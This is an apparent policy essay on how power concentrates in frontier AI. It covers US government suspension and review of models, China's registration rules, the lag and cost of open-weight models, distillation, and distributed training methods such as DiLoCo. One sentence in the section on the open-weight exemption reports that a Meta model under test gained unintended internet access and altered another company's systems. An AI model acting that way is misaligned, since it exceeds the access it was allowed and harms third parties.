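Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the decision in court. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, who could not tell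 whether the June order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic for describing its product as a weapon until the government believed it.

The government's treatment of OpenAI makes it less likely that punishment is the whole explanation. On the day the government partly restored Mythos, OpenAI said it had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. It released the model publicly on 9 July. However, the government made this request before OpenAI's launch, whereas it gave Anthropic an order three days after Anthropic's launch. Officials may have been more hostile to Anthropic, or they may have learned of the jailbreak too late to ask for a delay.

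Amazon's part is also unclear. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and a competing developer, so it had reasons to want Fable to succeed and to want it to fail. If companies can report a rival's weaknesses in private and officials don't publish their evidence, outsiders can't tell a responsible warning from an attempt to hurt a competitor.

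### Customers and other countries

The suspension affected businesses that had never deliberately chosen Fable. A company whose software automatically used Anthropic's newest model could lose a service overnight. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the episode the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It advised clients to find every internal tool and AI agent that could send requests to the two models, and to check whether foreign employees could reach them indirectly. Switching to another model could restore service, but a business might have to test the replacement first to satisfy its regulators or customers.

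The order treated allies and adversaries alike. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards, yet British users lost access along with Russian ones. Foreign organisations also waited longer to get Mythos back. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for Glasswing's international partners, which used the model to defend against cyberattacks.

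A foreign government that had built public services on a closed American model would have learned that the US government could interrupt those services without warning. It could protect itself by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, funding a domestic developer, or having a second American supplier ready. A second supplier would be the cheapest option, but would not protect it against an order covering both companies.

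### The unpublished review programme

Ten days before the Fable order, Trump signed a separate order setting up voluntary government reviews of frontier models. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that this order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or clearance before release. Developers may give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency administers the programme's classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm.

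Officials finished the details by 1 August and presented them to companies at the White House on 4 August. They had still not published the details by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended the meeting or spoke to those who did.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the programme covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials from several parts of government would review the models and keep them in high-security environments, where even the developer's employees might have limited access.

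That restriction could harm a company more than a delayed launch would, because developers use unreleased models to write software and help build the next model. A month without one could slow their research as well as their sales. The restriction would also reduce the risk of an accident inside the company, which a review of public releases would not cover.

Reports differ on how many companies learned the details of the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those at the meeting. Nolan's source said only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

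Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to join the programme without seeing its terms. Only some developers had received the terms, whereas the FDA publishes its guidelines for medical devices. This could give the large companies an advantage even if officials judged every model fairly.

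### The exemption for open weights

Officials told the companies on 4 August that open-weight models, including Chinese ones, would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the officials also said they were considering extending the programme to these models.

Officials exempted open models from the first federal review programme after a lobbying campaign by Nvidia and many start-ups. An open developer doesn't have to wait 30 days or give up access to its own model during a review. This is some evidence against Sacks's warning that regulators might shut open models out.

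But Nolan reports that some open developers fear being left out, with customers preferring closed models that seem to have the government's approval. This could seriously disadvantage open developers if insurers or public agencies began to ask for a government review, as happened with recognised credit ratings. The simplest remedy would be to let open developers volunteer for the same review, though some did not know whether they were allowed to.

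*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) objects to the exemption on safety grounds. During a test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 gained unintended internet access and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt the model from being tested for whether it might attack other computers. He is right that publishing a model's weights does not remove this danger.

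### Voluntary in name only

MacCarthy also calls the programme "voluntary in name only", because the government could impose export controls on a company that refused to take part. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a critic of AI regulation, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime".

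A company can still refuse a review, release its model and challenge any order in court, which it could not do under a real licensing law. Judging by the legal arguments in the Fable case, it might win. But it could lose weeks of sales before a judge ruled. The leading companies also had a reason to avoid a public fight, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to list on the stock market, and investors would not welcome a sudden ban on their main product.

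The threat is also strongest against American companies that sell closed models and weakest against a Chinese developer whose weights are already on thousands of computers. It could therefore weaken the American companies that lead the market, the opposite of what critics of regulatory capture usually predict. However, smaller closed developers might suffer more because they have less money to survive a suspension.

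### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised to monitor dangerous capabilities and prevent their models from breaking into computers. An internal team and an outside auditor would check whether these controls worked and report to an independent committee of the board.

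The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also doesn't require a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. CNA reported that in December they agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by then.

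No small company signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Amazon, Microsoft, AMD and Palantir among the companies that were represented at the meeting but did not sign. It also mentions other technology leaders without naming them, so smaller firms may have attended, but nothing indicates that they helped write the accord.

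The accord can't directly exclude anyone, because it gives officials no power to block a release and does not bind other companies. It could hurt competitors later if its measures became law, which the document allows for. Six large companies would then have written much of the standard everyone else had to meet. A start-up with a board of two founders and an investor could not easily form an independent committee. A revenue threshold would solve most of this problem. The six also have different interests, since Meta and Nvidia publish open-weight models and would probably resist a standard that only closed models could meet.

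### China's registration system

China has required official clearance for most public chatbots since August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China if it offers generative AI that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials test the model before registering it and can refuse it, so registration works much like prior approval. The rules exempt systems that a company uses only internally or does not offer to the public in mainland China.

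The administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. The total passed 600 in November 2025. There are fewer competing developers than registered services, because one company can register several services and many companies have adapted somebody else's model. Still, China had far more than a few approved suppliers. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all developed their own models, and the larger companies cut their prices sharply in 2024.

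Some developers dropped out, including the start-up 01.AI, which stopped training its largest models in early 2025, though training costs and cheap competition were probably bigger problems for it than registration. Nobody can know how many companies China would have had without the system. But the government wanted a strong domestic AI industry and cleared hundreds of services, so requiring approval does not inevitably produce a monopoly. Foreign developers have fared worse. Companies that build public services on another developer's model must use a registered one, which favours Chinese suppliers, although OpenAI and Anthropic choose not to sell in China.

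Technical requirements from February 2024 set the conditions on content. They list 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" such as inciting people to overthrow the government. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. It must also write 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. A national standard that replaced these requirements in late 2025 kept much the same approach.

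Some of the questions that a model should answer are about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether. It has to train the model to discuss politics in an acceptable way, which gives the state influence over what hundreds of services say as well as what they leave out. This is close to the imaginary market in the first section, where ten firms compete but one approver decides what they may discuss.

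Even with published numbers, officials keep a good deal of discretion. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed its first assessment for unclear reasons. The company asked others what to change and passed the second time, but the process took months. A large company that has already registered several models would find this guesswork much easier than a new one would.

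### Discretion with and without a statute

Critics of licensing can fairly say that the Fable case shows how officials would behave with more power. The administration used a doubtful legal argument to withdraw a product over a narrow flaw, did not give its reasons in writing, and restored it after private negotiations. A licensing law would give officials a much firmer legal basis for doing the same.

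Blocking a licensing law would leave the government with the export-law power it used in June. Limiting that power would require Congress to change export law, for example by stating that answering a foreigner's question is not an export. During the suspension, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open process set out in law. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

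Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT is an example of a more open process. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data and published its reasons, which included the lack of age checks. In April it published a list of changes for OpenAI to make, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. Users lost ChatGPT for about four weeks, longer than they lost Fable, so the more open process was not quicker. But publication let other developers read the list and correct the same faults, and it gave OpenAI written reasons that it could challenge in court.

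A guaranteed hearing may come too late to help. The FRONTIER Act would allow a 45-day provisional order, and the whole Fable suspension would have fitted within that period. The Commerce Secretary would first have had to find an imminent danger of catastrophe, which would have been difficult to show for a jailbreak that revealed flaws other models could also find.

Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, argues that any regulations would be out of date within 48 hours of being written. This is a reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but it doesn't apply to rules of procedure. Congress could require written reasons, a deadline and quick access to a judge without deciding which jailbreaks matter. China's system suggests that Congress should also list the dangers officials may consider, because a published test can still be a test of political opinions.

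Secret negotiation also favours companies with resources to offer. Anthropic could assign engineers to a new safeguard, lend staff to the government and provide computing power for its tests. A developer with 20 employees might not have been able to get an equally safe model back in 18 days.

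## How far open-weight models limit concentration

Officials could not have withdrawn an open-weight model the way they withdrew Fable 5, but such a model limits the power of the leading companies only if it works nearly as well as theirs and people can afford to run it. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones and usually much cheaper. Most of them come from China, and the largest needs about 20 specialised processors to run.

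### Measuring the lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, compared with its October 2025 estimate of three months.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the available open-weight model with the highest score on Epoch AI's capability index. They then found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better, and measured the lag from that date. Because every score has a margin of error, they recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. They treated the open model as level with the leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the leader's,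 the lag rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot, illustrates the difference between the two standards. It scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The margins of error run from about 148 to 159 for Kimi and from 151 to 161 for Gemini, so the two models may count as level under the looser standard but not under the stricter one.

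Four months is probably a low estimate of the lag. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. It also mentions that private tests may overstate the lag, because researchers often run open models through outside hosts, which may not run them well.

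In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports its tests of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for the open models of 2025.

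Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer estimates, one for hacking and one for working out from photographs how to assemble furniture.

| What the test measured | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
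| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The later figures come from different tests, so they don't show that open models have fallen further behind since May. A lag of four to seven months fits all of these figures, though it may be somewhat longer on unfamiliar work.

The lag also varies widely from task to task, as Moonshot's next model showed. The company put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Within a day of launch, K3 had replaced Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for building web pages, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early tests might overstate how reliably the model did real work. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested K3 together. The Decoder's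 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but remained far behind the leading American models.

### When a few months matter

A hospital that uses a model to summarise records needs summaries its doctors can rely on. Once an open model is good enough for that, the hospital loses little by using it, even if closed models have improved further. For the hospital, the lag between open and closed models meant a single delay of a few months. But it remains a disadvantage for buyers that need to stay ahead of someone else, such as a bank whose attackers use the newest models or a developer using AI to build its next model, because the best closed models keep improving.

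For most buyers, the choice between open and closed models depends on the cost of a mistake. In an invented example, an open model costs $0.50 per task and succeeds 80% of the time, while a closed model costs $10 and succeeds 90% of the time. If each failure costs *F* dollars to fix, the average cost of a task is 0.50 + 0.2*F* with the open model and 10 + 0.1*F* with the closed one. The two are equal when *F* is 95. A company sorting customers' emails should use the open model, because a misfiled email costs much less than $95, while a company changing its payment software should use the closed one, because a failure could cost more.

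The number of tasks that open-weight models can do seems to be growing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argued in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion a year in revenue. By contrast, it said, nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025.

However, a constant lag would become more serious if AI improved faster. If developers made as much progress in four months as they now make in a year, an open model four months behind would be a year behind by today's standards. A few organisations would then hold far stronger AI than everybody else, as Howard feared, and open weights would do less to prevent it.

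### Prices and hosts

Open-weight models are cheaper than closed ones of similar ability, but the difference varies widely. AISI calculated the cost of its tests from developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models always solved, the closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, a ratio of about 2.5. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28, a ratio of about 45. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report from November that found American models cost up to 30 times as much per token (a piece of text, often part of a word) as Chinese ones.

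Some of this difference comes from competition among hosts, which pushes an open model's price towards the cost of computing. A closed developer can charge well above that cost if its model is better than the alternatives.

Kimi K3 does not fit this account very well so far. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven hosts offering it on the day the weights came out, but most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Perhaps the hosts had not had time to undercut one another, or Moonshot's price was already close to the cost of computing.

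The model's licence may also be a factor. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot could demand a share of the income or refuse. The largest hosts therefore cannot lawfully compete with Moonshot to sell access to K3 without its consent, though a small business can run its own copy without asking.

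### Downloads, traffic and paying customers

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the most detailed count of open-weight models, tracking about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Its regional totals reached 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. Lambert campaigns for more American investment in open models, so he has a reason to emphasise China's lead, though the data come from Hugging Face.

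Downloads are a poor measure of use. The site counts every request for a model's files, including automated ones. A software company that fetches a small model afresh for each of 20 daily tests generates 600 downloads in a 30-day month from testing alone, while a bank that downloads a large model once and serves 10,000 employees generates one. The count misses some heavy use, but it greatly exaggerates the number of users, particularly for small models. About three-quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (weights). Few of these models could replace the best closed models for difficult work.

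Meta's Llama shows how far downloads and use can diverge. It had 476 million downloads by March 2026, the second-highest total. But on OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models, Llama's share of the traffic among the ten most-used open models fell from 37% to zero between January and August 2025.

OpenRouter's figures measure use more directly. According to Uren, 60% of American token requests through the service went to open-weight models in August 2026, and most of those models were Chinese. But OpenRouter is designed for switching between models, so its customers are probably more interested in cheap alternatives than most businesses are. Menlo's survey of American companies, described earlier, found much lower shares.

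| Measure, 2026 | Open-weight share |
|---|---|
| American tokens sent through OpenRouter, August | 60% |
| American businesses' use of models (Menlo) | 19% |
| American businesses' spending on models (Menlo) | 4% |

Menlo's figures imply that companies paid about 5.6 times as much per unit of use for closed models as for open ones (closed models had 96% of spending and 81% of use; open models had 4% and 19%). Open models can therefore account for much more use than their share of spending suggests. They can also lower closed models' prices without gaining share, because a leading company may cut its prices to keep a customer. But open models have not stopped the leading companies from collecting nearly all the money.

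The congressional report also looked at three companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This made it less dependent on Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell coding tools that compete with Cursor. These examples show that large American companies trust open models with some of their work, though three are too few to establish how common this is.

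Users of open models seem to switch easily. Lambert and Brand report that DeepSeek's share of traffic among OpenRouter's leading open models fell from 76% in June 2025 to 31% in January 2026. Xiaomi went from nothing to 27% within about a month of releasing a new model. A low introductory price could explain some of that jump, but customers could hardly have moved so quickly if switching were difficult.

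### Free weights and expensive machines

Anyone who runs a model must keep its weights in the memory of accelerators, which are processors built for AI. Moonshot says Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Stored at 4 bits, or half a byte, each, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes. The published files are somewhat larger, at 1,560 gigabytes. With 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size, at least 20 accelerators are needed to hold the weights (1,560/80 = 19.5), and conversations take up additional memory.

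K3 is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many parts, only a few of which process each piece of text. SemiAnalysis cites Moonshot's statement that K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. This greatly reduces the computation but not the memory needed, because the next piece of text may use different experts.

The table applies the same calculation to other models. The sizes for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro come from The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open AI model*. The last row is the upper end of what Alibaba said in September it planned to build, as reported in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

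| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits each | 80-gigabyte accelerators, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | 1, or a good laptop |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Alibaba's largest planned size | 10 trillion | 5,000 GB | 63 |

The hospital in the earlier example could run its own model for $300,000 a year, compared with $400,000 for a closed service. It could not run K3 for $300,000. Servers usually hold eight accelerators, so the hospital would need three servers, or 24 accelerators. At $2.50 an hour each, renting them would cost 24 × $2.50 × 8,760 hours, or about $526,000 a year, excluding staff.

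Using a host would be far cheaper for the hospital than renting its own machines, because a host can keep the same machines busy with many customers' requests. Suppose the hospital summarises a million records a year, each with 5,000 tokens to read and 500 to write. At the price most hosts charge for K3, reading would cost $15,000 and writing $7,500. The hospital would need more than 20 times as much work before renting its own machines was worthwhile.

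The best open weights therefore let most organisations choose between hosts, but not do without one. This moves some of the concentration to whoever owns the hardware, and three companies already control about two-thirds of the world's cloud capacity. An organisation that can change hosts is still better off than one using a closed model. But a government that wanted to stop companies using K3 could pressure a few dozen hosts, which is much easier than finding every copy.

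People who insist on using their own machines can run a smaller model, but it will be further behind the frontier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind. People who rent computing from a host can use models that are four to seven months behind.

### Who makes the weights

The supply of open weights is itself concentrated. Lambert and Brand count 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, 723 million of American models and 163 million of European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million, about 46% of the total, and Llama had 23%. Those two shares alone would put the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) above 2,600, well over the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. In February, 69% of newly published adapted models were based on Qwen.

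An index of 2,600 means less here than it would among closed models, because Alibaba can't withdraw the copies or raise their price. But the company still decides what goes into a model that thousands of others are built on, including the political restrictions described earlier, and what the next version will be like.

Nearly all the important open models depend on a rich sponsor. Alibaba pays for Qwen out of its large retail and cloud business, and the hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek and paid for its early models. In the United States, Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI have all published weights while earning their money elsewhere. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit founded by a billionaire, publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. Its models had 14.8 million downloads from August 2025 to March 2026.

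Companies that publish open weights can also decide to withhold the weights of later models. Meta was the leading American publisher of weights until 2025, but it released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a service. Epoch AI's list of models shows that Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus while it led the world in downloads of open-weight models.

Chinese developers have trained their models with much less computing power than their American rivals. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that by late October no released Chinese model was thought to have used 10²⁶ training operations, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth as many. On those estimates, the strongest Chinese open-weight models would fall below the compute thresholds in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. This weakens the fear that those laws would shut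 out open models, but it also means the laws could miss a dangerous one.

### How much of the short lag comes from copying

Distillation is one way to catch up with less computing power. A developer trains its model on a closed model's answers, and can so learn from solutions that another company paid to discover. American companies say Chinese developers do this on a large scale, but how much it explains their ability to catch up is disputed.

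In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Moonshot says it trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 480 times as many. Copied answers on this scale could supply very little of a model's general knowledge.

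Outputs copied from another company's model might still matter a great deal at the end of training, when a model learns to write working code or use other software. This stage needs far fewer examples than earlier training, and good examples are expensive to produce. Anthropic has an interest in attributing its rivals' progress to copying, and those rivals have an interest in denying it.

The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at hacking. This is plausible because a developer can only copy the answers it receives, and closed models refuse many requests about cyberattacks. But Moonshot may have put less effort into those skills. The American models had also just improved unusually fast, and AISI said Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed. Distillation could also explain why open models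 do worse on private tests, but Epoch AI's explanation, that their developers train harder for public tests, fits equally well.

The best evidence would be how the lag changes if closed developers manage to stop distillation. If it grows to a year, distillation was responsible for much of the catching up. If it stays near six months, the Chinese developers' own research probably mattered more. The result would also show how far the action Amodei wants against distillation would set back Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

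### Why companies publish weights, and why they might stop

A company that spends many millions of dollars on a model and gives it away usually expects to earn the money back on something else. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, and Alibaba rents out computers to run models on. A Lawfare article compares China's open models to the cheap telephone equipment that Chinese companies once sold to developing countries, on the grounds that the weights are almost free but useless without the rest of the technology.

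A company can also release open models to hurt its competitors. In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj argued that control of complementary assets, such as computing infrastructure, would probably leave AI in the hands of a few companies. They thought the best hope for open AI might be a "rogue" technology giant that used openness against the others. Meta, for example, had little to lose by giving models away when it earned its money from advertising and OpenAI earned its money from models.

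Competition is rather fragile if it depends on companies publishing weights to weaken their rivals, because a company has less reason to continue once it catches up and can charge for its own models. The Manhattan Institute adds that leading American companies keep even their older weights private, partly because they fear distillation.

Regulation can also change how a developer releases a model. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), by Tori Qiu, Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, studies one company that builds a generalist model and a second company that adapts it to a particular field. A regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open-source, and penalises developers whose models fall short. The paper finds that the generalist model's performance determines whether a larger penalty or a stricter definition has more effect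 on how its developer releases it.

An example with invented figures shows why both the exemption for open models and the definition of "open" matter. Suppose publishing a model would cost its developer $60 million in lost subscriptions and bring in $40 million in extra cloud business. The developer would lose $20 million by publishing, so it would keep the model closed. If closed models faced an extra $25 million in compliance costs, it would publish. But if the law counted a model as open only when its training data were also public, and preparing the data cost $10 million, the loss from publishing would rise to $30 million and the developer would keep the model closed. For a model that earned $1 billion in subscriptions, neither the exemption nor the definition would make any difference. Exemptions for open models, like the EU's, are therefore most likely to affect models some way behind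 the best.

The largest uncertainty is now China's policy on open weights. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China has supported open weights partly to make up for its shortage of computing power and to give its chipmakers models to design for. They expected China to move towards letting companies publish basic models freely, requiring a security review for frontier models, and keeping the most sensitive models in the country. According to The Wire China, Reuters reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models.

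On 16 October the government proposed export controls on model weights. ChinaTalk explains that they would cover any model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. Weights already published would be exempt, and The Straits Times reports that exports involving open-source AI would qualify for simplified procedures such as automatic licensing. The public could comment until 15 November.

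*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the American think tank CNAS, treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open models. The promise of automatic licences suggests a smaller change, at least at first. But officials can stop granting licences automatically at any time, and the top-ten rule would let them control almost any model good enough to compete with the American leaders. Critics of licensing in the United States fear that officials will decide which models the public may use, and Chinese officials may soon have much of that power over which of the best open-weight models people in other countries can use.

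If they used it to stop all new releases, every existing copy of Kimi K3 would keep working, and hosts could still compete to run it. But after a year, users who had been six months behind the frontier would be 18 months behind, unless an American or European company had published something better.

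## Whether training can be spread beyond a few data centres

If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, somebody else would have to train new open models. Several groups are trying to do this by combining computers in many places over the internet instead of using a large data centre. They have trained a model with 72 billion weights this way. But their training runs have used roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest frontier models. A company organised each of the main runs.

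### Why training normally happens in one place

Training a large model on a single processor would take far too long, so developers divide each batch of text among thousands. In the simplest arrangement, every processor has a copy of the model and calculates how the weights should change to reduce the model's error on its share of the text. The processors then average their results, update every copy in the same way and start the next batch. Without the averaging, the copies would become separate models.

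Training a model across many processors takes very fast connections. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that processors in one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in one data centre exchange tens of gigabytes a second. Internet connections usually carry hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousand times less than the links between servers. Every processor also has to wait for the slowest one. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 processors, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

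A model with 72 billion weights has 72 billion changes to exchange at each step. At 16 bits each, they come to 144 gigabytes, or 1,152 gigabits, which takes about 19 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit a second. Compressed to 4 bits each, they take just under five minutes. (The usual ways of averaging move about twice as much data, so these times are optimistic.)

The table assumes that the calculations for one step take 40 seconds. It shows the share of their time the processors would spend calculating, and how much that share rises if they exchange changes only once every 500 steps.

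| Exchange | Calculating | Exchanging | Share of time calculating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits | 40 seconds | 1,152 seconds | 3% |
| Every step, 4 bits | 40 seconds | 288 seconds | 12% |
| Every 500 steps, 16 bits | 20,000 seconds | 1,152 seconds | 95% |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 20,000 seconds | 288 seconds | 99% |

Home connections are slower still. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek's V3 at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second would take about 5,000 years if the computers exchanged updates at every step.

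### How DiLoCo works

The best-known way to communicate less often is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each participant starts with a copy of the same model and its own share of the text. It trains its copy for 500 steps by an ordinary method, without contacting the others, and then calculates how much each weight has changed. The participants average these changes and use the result to update the shared model. This "outer" update has momentum, so it partly continues in the direction of earlier updates. Each participant then trains a copy of the updated model for another 500 steps.

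If the shared weights are *θ* and participant *i* finishes with *θᵢ*, the average movement among *k* participants is Δ = (1/*k*) Σ(*θ* − *θᵢ*). For example, suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and four participants finish with 0.46, 0.44, 0.48 and 0.42. The weight has fallen by 0.05 on average, so the outer update moves the shared weight to 0.45, before any scaling or momentum is applied.

This might fail because the copies can drift apart over the 500 steps between exchanges. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested it in *DiLoCo* with eight participants and a model of 150 million weights. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means it predicts text better), compared with 15.30 for a model that used the same amount of computation and exchanged changes at every step. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse. But their largest model had 400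 million weights, so these results alone provide little evidence about models hundreds of times bigger.

The method also becomes less efficient as more participants join. Epoch AI, citing later research, says that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as one in a data centre to produce an equally good model. Nobody has tried DiLoCo with anywhere near that many participants.

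### Sending less, and splitting the model

Participants can also leave out most of the changes. In Covenant-72B, the largest well-documented run, each participant sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096 weights. Each change took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to identify its position, so a block needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending every change at 32 bits would have taken 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Participants recorded what they left out and added most of it to their next update, so small changes that kept pointing in the same direction were eventually sent.

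DiLoCo still requires each participant to have enough memory for the whole model. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre processors, which very few individuals own. Pluralis Research, a company that wants people to train models on gaming computers, instead splits the model between participants. One participant holds the first few layers and sends its results to another, who holds the next few, and so on to the end. Corrections then travel back along the same route.

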